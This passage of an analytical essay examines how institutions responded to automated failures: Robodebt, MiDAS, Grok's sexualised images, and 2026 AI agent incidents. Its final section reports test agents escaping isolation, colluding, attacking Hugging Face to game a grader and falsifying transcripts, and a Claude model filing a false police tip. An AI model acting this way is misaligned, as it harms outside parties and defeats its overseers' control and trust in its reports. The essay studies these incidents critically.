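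Conceding a case can have the same effect. When the department reduced Masterton's debt to zero, it gave her the result she was owed but deprived everyone else of a test case. An agency that settles with everyone persistent enough to sue can keep an unlawful rule for a long time at modest cost. In Amato's case, by contrast, the government agreed to let the case go ahead even after recalculating her debt.

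Michigan's unemployment agency had similar trouble with MiDAS, a computer system that automatically accused people of fraud from October 2013 until 2015. The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings made without human involvement, and 93% were wrong. Where staff had taken some part, 44% were still wrong. Robodebt has no comparable figure, because the government cancelled the debts without establishing what each person really owed. Claimants in Michigan sued in September 2015, then spent years arguing about whether they had sued in time and whether they could claim damages from the state. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began.

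### Did automation outrun the courts?

The dates give some support to the view that it did. By the time Carney gave his first ruling, the department had already billed about 100,000 people using averaged income. Even if it had published and obeyed the ruling that day, those people would already have been billed, though it could still have refunded them. A court that waits for a complaint, hears both sides and gives reasons could not have kept up with 20,000 notices a week.

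However, the faulty rule did not need a computer, and the failures to stop it did not depend on how fast the notices went out. In 2015 department staff billed people on the same basis in a manual version of the scheme, and an officer decided Amato's debt. The lawyers who saw the problem in 2014 were not short of time. Whiteford (2021) writes that the government ignored evidence of unlawfulness as early as 2017, and Pro Bono Australia traces the fiasco to the way the policy was formulated, not to its implementation. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) puts much of the blame on the heads of the departments' legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior officials who did not press for answers. The anti-corruption investigation concluded that competent independent advice beforehand would very likely have prevented Cabinet from approving the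 scheme without a change in the law.

How much the officials knew is still disputed. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe it was a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. Using thousands of documents that the Royal Commission had since made public, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, thought there was a stronger case that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted outside the law, especially from 2017 onwards. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that Withnell and Wilson had acted corruptly. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister.

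Officials' behaviour seems to explain most of the delay, but automation explains much of the damage done during it. If the same officials had ignored the same warnings for 52 months with staff who could review only 20,000 cases a year, they would have reached about 87,000 people, a fifth of the number they actually billed. They would also have had less reason to resist the warnings. The government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and the savings depended on sending a huge number of notices with very few staff.

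But a smaller scheme might have lasted longer. Newspapers took up the story in December 2016 because so many people received demands at once. A department that wronged a few hundred people a month might have continued for decades, because each of them would have thought it was a personal misfortune. Even so, publicity was not enough to stop Robodebt. The pause in January 2017 was a good opportunity to ask the Solicitor-General whether averaging was lawful, but the government waited until 2019.

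### What money repaired

Recipients began a class action on the day the government abandoned averaging. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the action that sought the return of the money. The government then promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement added $112 million, including legal costs, in place of interest, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Divided among all 381,000 people who had paid, that would be less than $300 each. The payments went out in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

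This covered the money reasonably well, but paid nothing for distress. The documents released by the Royal Commission gave recipients grounds to reopen the case, and in September 2024 two of them sought permission to appeal against the settlement. The government agreed to a new settlement of $475 million in compensation in September 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. People who repaid a debt based wholly on averaging can take $1,750 without further proof, or apply for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The administrators expect to finish paying in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The affair has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

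Refunds in 2020 came too late to prevent harms such as rent missed in 2017. Some people took their own lives. Bereaved partners and relatives can claim under the new settlement if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and they suffered a recognised psychiatric illness as a result, but Beach acknowledged that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate". The settlement excludes people who received a notice and then supplied their own income details, if the department based the debt on those details. Their debts were never unlawful, though they may have spent weeks looking for old payslips.

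### What courts can order

A judge who finds one automated decision unlawful can set it aside, as the tribunal did hundreds of times. Correcting the rest requires an order that covers everyone to whom the agency applied the same rule. Murphy made one in June 2021. It declared a debt invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government had assumed that the person earned more than she reported, based solely on averaged tax data and with no evidence that her pay was steady. Because the declaration defined the invalid debts by the method used to calculate them, nobody had to examine each debt to decide the legal question. It came 19 months after the government had stopped using the method.

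Courts can act sooner by temporarily blocking a policy while they consider a case. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and when some of them sued in 2012, a federal judge stopped the state from cutting their budgets. The judge later extended this protection to everyone affected, and ruled in 2016 that the formula was too unreliable to be constitutional. The litigation took four years, but people kept their care in the meantime, so the delay did them much less harm. This kind of order requires somebody to sue early, and the judge may have to certify a class to protect everyone affected, because the US Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal judges generally may not block a policy on behalf of people who are not parties to the case. Class actions remain available.

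The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) tried to prevent courts and tribunals from being ignored again. It made 57 recommendations, including that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, that a public body audit them, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant rulings on social security. It also proposed a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, which the government has since introduced.

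It would be harder to design a remedy for everyone affected if the system learned. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough for anyone with payslips to check, and the department could find the debts that depended on it. If an agency replaces its model every few months, a court first has to establish which version was used in each case. American agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that they keep a dossier on each system with its purpose, test results and versions. A large enough change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies and require a new legal procedure. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

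The dossier would help a court work out whom to compensate. Deferring to audits is riskier. Robodebt passed something like an audit in April 2017, when the Ombudsman approved its rules in a report. Officials had misled him about the law, and the department's own staff had helped shape the report.

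## Grok's sexualised images and the response of regulators and legislators

Unlike the trading programs and Centrelink's software, Grok is AI in the current sense, a chatbot that learned from huge quantities of data and takes requests in ordinary language. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account that answers anyone who writes to it. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began asking that account to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Grok complied and posted the results publicly, where the people in the photographs could see them.

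### The person in the photograph

Grok served users who asked it to alter photographs of other people, but gave too little weight to the people depicted. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the user's satisfaction was part of the proxy goal, and the consent of the person depicted was an omitted attribute.

The two people wanted incompatible things, but the designers did not face a puzzle like the one about the vacant plot. British law already made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent, even one made by AI, and to possess such images of children. The rule was also not especially hard to build in, since Grok's account refused most of these requests within days of the company deciding that it should.

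The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that the omission was an accident. She argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and she cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. On 6 January 2026 X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. By that measure, the week was a success. The episode therefore suggests that designers may leave out what they have little incentive to include, but it is rather weak evidence that they cannot specify what people care about.

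### Counting the images

Two estimates of the number of sexualised images appeared on 22 January. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find images of women and the other to judge whether those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

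The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December and classified about 65% as sexualised. Grok made 4.6 million images in that time, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, which gives a total of about three million sexualised images. This figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000. Because that estimate is based on so few images, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

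Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or find out who had consented. Some people may have asked for pictures of themselves. But even if half of the 1.8 million images in the lower estimate were consensual, Grok's account was still posting 100,000 nonconsensual images a day. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At its average rate, Grok's account posted that many sexualised images in little more than five hours, though the numbers are not quite comparable because videos take more work than pictures.

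### What stopped the images

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, was among the first authorities to act. Most of the dates below come from Ofcom's notices, Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* and the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X |
| 8–9 January | X limits image-making by Grok's account to paying users |
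| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for anyone |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block, and Indonesia follows on 1 February |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation of X and xAI |
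| 6 February | Creating or requesting such images becomes a crime in Britain |
| 17 February | Ofcom announces tests of X and Grok with its own accounts |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| 2 December | An EU ban on AI systems that make such images takes effect |

The company's own restrictions accounted for most of the fall in sexualised images. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half of the images in a sample from late December showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, so much of the fall probably came before the announcement of 14 January. Limiting the feature to paying users had also greatly reduced the total number of images.

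Regulators may have helped bring about X's restrictions on Grok. X first restricted Grok three days after Ofcom contacted the company, and announced the wider restriction two days after Ofcom opened a formal case. A company can respond to the prospect of a penalty long before anyone imposes one, so a slow institution could have an effect much sooner than its procedures suggest. But X also faced public outrage and calls for app stores to remove it, and outsiders can't tell which pressure mattered most. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, but people there could still reach it.

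The January restrictions applied to Grok's account on X but not to its separate app and website, where AI Forensics reported that users could make far more explicit images. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users told it that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly.

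Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, Ofcom could investigate how X handled the images that Grok posted there, but not how the standalone Grok app and website made images. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act mainly covers services on which users share things with each other, search services and pornography. If a chatbot makes an illegal image for one user, without searching the internet or letting other users see the result, the Act generally does not apply unless the image is pornographic, and then it requires only an age check.

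### What punished it

Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had penalised X over the images by early December 2026. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it must first publish a provisional finding and let the company reply. Nine months into the case it had not published one, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In October, after X had fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography so that it could concentrate on illegal content.

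The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle, the case was still undecided on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. An earlier case under the same law suggests a decision might take two years. That was how long the Commission took to fine X €120 million, in December 2025, for offences that included misleading verification badges.

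Private lawsuits accuse xAI of failing to install standard safeguards and of training Grok on images of child abuse. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

Ofcom defends its pace by saying that a fair process produces decisions that "stick". If X persuaded a court that it had never had a proper chance to answer, the case might collapse. This is a good reason to take months over a fine, but not over stopping the harm. Ofcom can ask a court for a temporary order that makes internet providers block a site, but its online safety director told a parliamentary committee in October that it would need almost as much evidence as for a permanent one. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to that committee, suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take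 interim action in urgent cases. At the average rate in the New York Times estimate, an effective order on 5 January would have prevented about 600,000 images before X acted by itself three days later, but Ofcom would have had to issue it with hardly any investigation.

### Whether anyone can recall the copies

Images are harder to undo than trades because there is no record of everyone who has a copy. By 15 January, a week after the first restriction, X had removed many of Grok's posts, but 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still public on X. If the sample was representative, about 6,700 such images were still public that day. Engadget reported that some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

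New rules in the United States and Britain require platforms to take down sexual deepfakes within 48 hours. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline and mostly leaves victims to find and report the images. They searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for such material. For 26 members, search engines still linked their names to pornographic pages on sites that no longer existed, in some cases because the authorities had seized the domain.

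Britain's Report Remove service can somewhat limit the spread of intimate images of people under 18. It lets them turn an image of themselves into a digital fingerprint, which participating platforms use to block new uploads. It does not delete copies from private computers or block uploads to sites that refuse to take part, and classmates or employers who have seen the picture may still remember it after it is deleted. Robodebt's victims could at least recover the money, but most of the harm that Grok's images did is irreversible once other people have seen them. Stopping such images within the first hour therefore matters far more than fining the company over a year later.

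### The AI Act before Grok

The EU already had an AI law, though it was not written to address this problem. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, requires transparency in some other cases, and treats everything else as low risk.

The proposal had no category for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) describes how this gap troubled negotiators once ChatGPT became popular. Parliament and the member states added rules for such models, and argued about the most powerful ones until the last days of negotiations in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

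Legislators had considered deepfakes from the start, but as a kind of deception. The 2021 proposal required people who made them to disclose that they were artificial, and a duty to label deepfakes began to apply on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The labelling rule, like Grok, did not take account of the person depicted. A label helps viewers who might otherwise be fooled, but it does little for a woman in a sexualised image, who is humiliated even if everyone knows that a machine made it.

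### The amendments of 2026

In November 2025, six weeks before the surge on X, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act and postpone some duties. The proposal did not mention sexualised images. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* that by 4 February, Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the countries that wanted to add a ban because of Grok. He also reported that legal constraints might keep new prohibitions out of a package already under negotiation. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement that included a ban on 7 May, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

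The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* compares the original dates with the new ones.

| Duty | Original date | Date after amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, policing and access to essential services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of AI systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
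| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

The EU postponed the strictest duties by 16 months, six days before they were due to take effect. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to check compliance.

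The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Legislators thus spelled out a consent requirement that Grok's makers had omitted. A company breaks the ban by offering a system intended to produce such material, or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The penalty can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

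Their wording also leaves a gap, because the preamble excludes realistic, partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. Both estimates of Grok's output included pictures of people in revealing clothing, so the ban would not cover an unknown and possibly large share of the images counted. X's restriction of 14 January went further on this point than the law that followed 11 months later, although the restriction applied only to Grok's account on X. Other laws, such as those on privacy, may still protect the people in these pictures.

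A wider ban could also have done harm. In April AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin organisation that is usually critical of AI companies, warned that a ban might punish developers of open-source models who had taken reasonable precautions if somebody else bypassed them. The final text partly addresses this concern by making the standard for safeguards depend on how a developer releases its system. It also exempts programs that let shoppers virtually try on clothes, provided they expose no intimate parts. Both exceptions protect something worthwhile, but makers of undressing apps could argue in court that their products qualify.

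### Law that arrives late

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant warned in 2011 of the pacing problem, law's tendency to trail technology. Verfassungsblog notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. The EU needed 39 months to turn the Commission's proposal into a law in force. (The article also mentions the other way to close the gap, which is to slow the technology down.)

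Yet the pacing problem explains only part of what went wrong with Grok. The Digital Services Act was already in force and required X to assess its risks. Vergnolle found that X published three annual reports without assessing Grok, and that in one of them it classified the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe needs more rules or needs to enforce the ones it has. Britain's Parliament passed a law in June 2025 that made it an offence to create intimate images without consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the damage was done. In both cases legislators had kept up with the technology reasonably well, and the delay came between passing the law and using it.

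Legislators acted quickly once they wanted to, and the ban became law within seven months of the surge. That is about a tenth of the time between the Act's first proposal and the date when its high-risk duties are now due to begin. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list itself, but a new prohibition needs approval by Parliament and the member states. They approved this one quickly because a suitable bill was already under consideration and very few politicians wanted to defend undressing apps, but there may be no such bill when the next error appears.

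Collingridge's dilemma, that people can change a technology easily only before they know what it will do, fits the regulation of general-purpose models better than it fits Grok's sexualised images. In 2021 general-purpose models had few users or political defenders, but the Commission did not foresee their importance. By the end of 2023 their importance was obvious, and companies were lobbying hard to keep them out of the Act. The harm from sexualised images, however, was known years in advance. The feature was also easy to change after it became popular, because X ran it on its own computers and could alter it for everyone at once. The only obstacle was the company's reluctance. The feature would have been hard to change if xAI had let people download the model.

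### The case for waiting

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the pacing problem, in which law lags behind technology, is often not a problem. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), he argues that a wide gap between the two may be a reason to hold back, because rules for a technology nobody understands are likely to be bad. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A firm that could build a factory this year can also build it next year, when it will know more about demand, and keeping that choice open has value. Legislators have the same kind of option when they can regulate now or decide later.

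A simple example shows how valuable waiting can be. Suppose a proposed rule is equally likely to be well aimed, with a value of 10, or badly aimed, with a value of −8. Passing it now is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 on average. If legislators wait a year and by then know which it is, they will pass it only if it is well aimed. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 10 = 5 on average, minus the harm the rule would have prevented during the year. Waiting is better if that harm is less than 4.

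The answer changes if bad rules are easy to repeal. If legislators could withdraw a badly aimed rule soon enough to limit its damage to 2, passing it now would be worth 4, and waiting would be better only if the year's harm was below 1. So the case for waiting to regulate is strongest where laws are hard to undo, and people who trust legislatures to correct their errors promptly have less reason to accept it.

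The AI Act's history gives Rinehart some support. Its drafters overlooked general-purpose models, and the EU had to postpone the main duties before they applied. In the preamble to the amendments, legislators conceded that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected. Companies had spent money preparing for the August 2026 deadline, so postponing it rewarded those that had done nothing. But the early law was also useful in 2026, because legislators could add the ban to an existing list of prohibitions, with penalties and authorities already in place.

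Waiting is much less attractive when the harm comes quickly and cannot be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used similar reasoning to argue for caution about building on wild land. People who leave a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but once they have built the dam they cannot get the valley back. Similarly, a restriction on an image tool can end as soon as it proves unnecessary, but publishing the pictures cannot be undone. Waiting would also have revealed little about these images, since nobody seriously expected further evidence to show that they were harmless.

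Rinehart replies to critics that waiting for new statutes does not mean doing nothing, because American regulators already have consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 relevant federal documents to work with. His argument therefore depends on how promptly officials use their existing powers. On 19 January, Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Grok had continued operating in the United States with limited government intervention.

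## The AI agent incidents of 2026

Every sexualised picture that Grok posted began with a user's request, but in two cases that came to light later in 2026, nobody had asked for the harmful act. Both involved AI agents, which are programs built on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Their developers were testing them at the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

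In the summer of 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a very hard test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, about 1,200 of them found each other on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, with fewer safeguards than its public products.

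The agents were trying to raise their scores. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic grader to check how they had got them. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the grader. The grader did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

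A test score is a proxy goal, and this one left out the interests of everybody outside the test. Better understanding of the instructions would not have helped. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced it.

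### Eight weeks of signs

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI's security team opens a case |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents get back onto the internet |
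| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents of unknown origin attacked it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

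OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time but, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, did not know that it should. Some of its staff knew part of what was happening, but the managers who dealt with the outage on 5 July were unaware of the message board that another team had noticed in late May. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. The agents set up a new board on the day the rebuilding ended. OpenAI decided to stop nearly eight weeks after someone there first noticed a sign of the problem. The whole attack on Hugging Face took five days near the end of that period.

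Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion after the agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of days. The leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff used an open model on their own computers. This supports Schneier's expectation that people who correct errors will get faster too. The Record reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without this analysis, although the alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own monitoring.

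*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, a database, some code repositories and a number of internal passwords and keys. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models or software it offers to the public. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the keys, so most of the damage was reversible with a lot of work, except where data had been copied. Some agents put private test material into a public dataset, and deleting it would not recover any copies people had already downloaded.

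### A false tip about a murder

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes cases in which the company's Claude models got past restrictions on real websites and servers, or submitted a form they should not have submitted. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local governments in the United States. Anthropic called the real-world impact "minimal", briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

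In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, writing as a witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

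Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days. The police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, two days before it told the public. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic is also changing its training.

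Anthropic had already struggled to find such errors. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a fourth from January. Staff came across the missing records in August while preparing material for outside investigators. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

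### What the law required

California has a law for this kind of event. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). The law firm O'Melveny lists what counts as such an incident:

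- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their theft or alteration, if it leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

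OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was hurt. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a California Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The statute's clause on deception makes that conclusion less certain. Sixteen days after the hearing, investigators published evidence that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The statute exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The statute also requires the deception to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's lawyers could dispute.

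The false tip fell well outside SB 53. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to have information about an offence, but only if the person knows he has none, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip.

If SB 53 had covered unauthorised internet access, and if the team's observation in late May counted as a discovery, OpenAI would have had to report it by about mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The state could not have done much with the report. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the Office of Emergency Services reviews such reports, may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. SB 53 does not put the office in charge of OpenAI's tests. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write the report, and someone senior would probably have read it, so the news might have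 reached the managers who lacked it in July.

In the Philadelphia case, even the broadest reporting duty would have changed very little, because the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Wiener believes it would have covered the attack. The shutdown requirement would have added nothing, since OpenAI already had the means to stop its tests. An auditor might have asked who at the company received reports of agents reaching the internet, but an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that developed between May and July. SB 53 was the compromise that followed, and legislators weakened it further after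 the technology industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

### Who investigated

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the attack. Three researchers spent six days on it and produced a 91-page report. They looked only at 26 June to 13 July, and agreed at OpenAI's request not to assess its safeguards, the extent of its security failures or the quality of its response. These limits excluded the question of why the warning in late May had no effect, as well as the week after 13 July, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. There was so much material that the researchers relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and the researchers wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

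METR later agreed to wider terms with Anthropic, including eight weeks and an option to extend. But in both cases, METR could see only what the company agreed to show it.

Public bodies did less. Besides the Assembly's hearing, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack, and members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, "to little avail" according to Mission Local. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found unsanctioned behaviour by a Claude model in its own tests, which suggests that a public institution with access can find such errors itself. But the institute depends on developers for early access. In September, a British MP quoted in Infosecurity Magazine raised concerns about reports that Anthropic had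 not let the institute test a newer model before release.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. On 10 November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California would need to do.

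The developers corrected themselves much faster. Within weeks of the alert on 19 July, OpenAI had locked away the research model, delayed its most advanced training runs, and begun adding isolation and monitoring. No court or legislature helped stop the attack or the false tip.

### Two readings of a small harm

An optimist can point out that nobody was injured, that Hugging Face detected the intruders within days and repaired nearly everything, and that both developers published embarrassing accounts and changed their practices. The agents were also less formidable than one might expect from the numbers. They got in each other's way, most of their attempts to falsify records failed, and hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive a grader that was not monitoring them. On this reading, small failures exposed the weaknesses while they were still easy to fix, as Popper hoped piecemeal reform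 would do.

But the correction came too late to explain why the harm was small. By the time Hugging Face reacted, the agents had been inside its systems for days and could have done far worse. They were after a test score, and destroying things would not have helped. One agent decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but continued to use its stolen access. In Philadelphia, a spam filter kept the harm small. The room for correction in these cases came mostly from what the agents happened to be trying to do, whereas Tocqueville's Americans owed much of theirs to geography.

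The ability to stop agents like these may not last. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that within six months models would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This is her personal judgement, but she had read the transcripts, and similar worries prompted many of the calls for slower development that year. In Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI raises a simpler worry, that models anyone can download are only months behind and criminals will be able to give equally capable agents a worse goal. Nobody will then be able to stop every agent at once, as OpenAI could.

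The public also learned of these events largely because the companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI did not have to publish its technical report, and Philadelphia's police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them. But the companies did not disclose everything promptly. On 4 September, outsiders reported about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a small German wiki, which the agents had taken over to message each other. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. According to Mission Local, the takeover happened in May. The outsiders could find the posts because the wiki was public, whereas the messages about Hugging Face were on OpenAI's own computers.

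## Proposals to slow AI so that institutions can keep up

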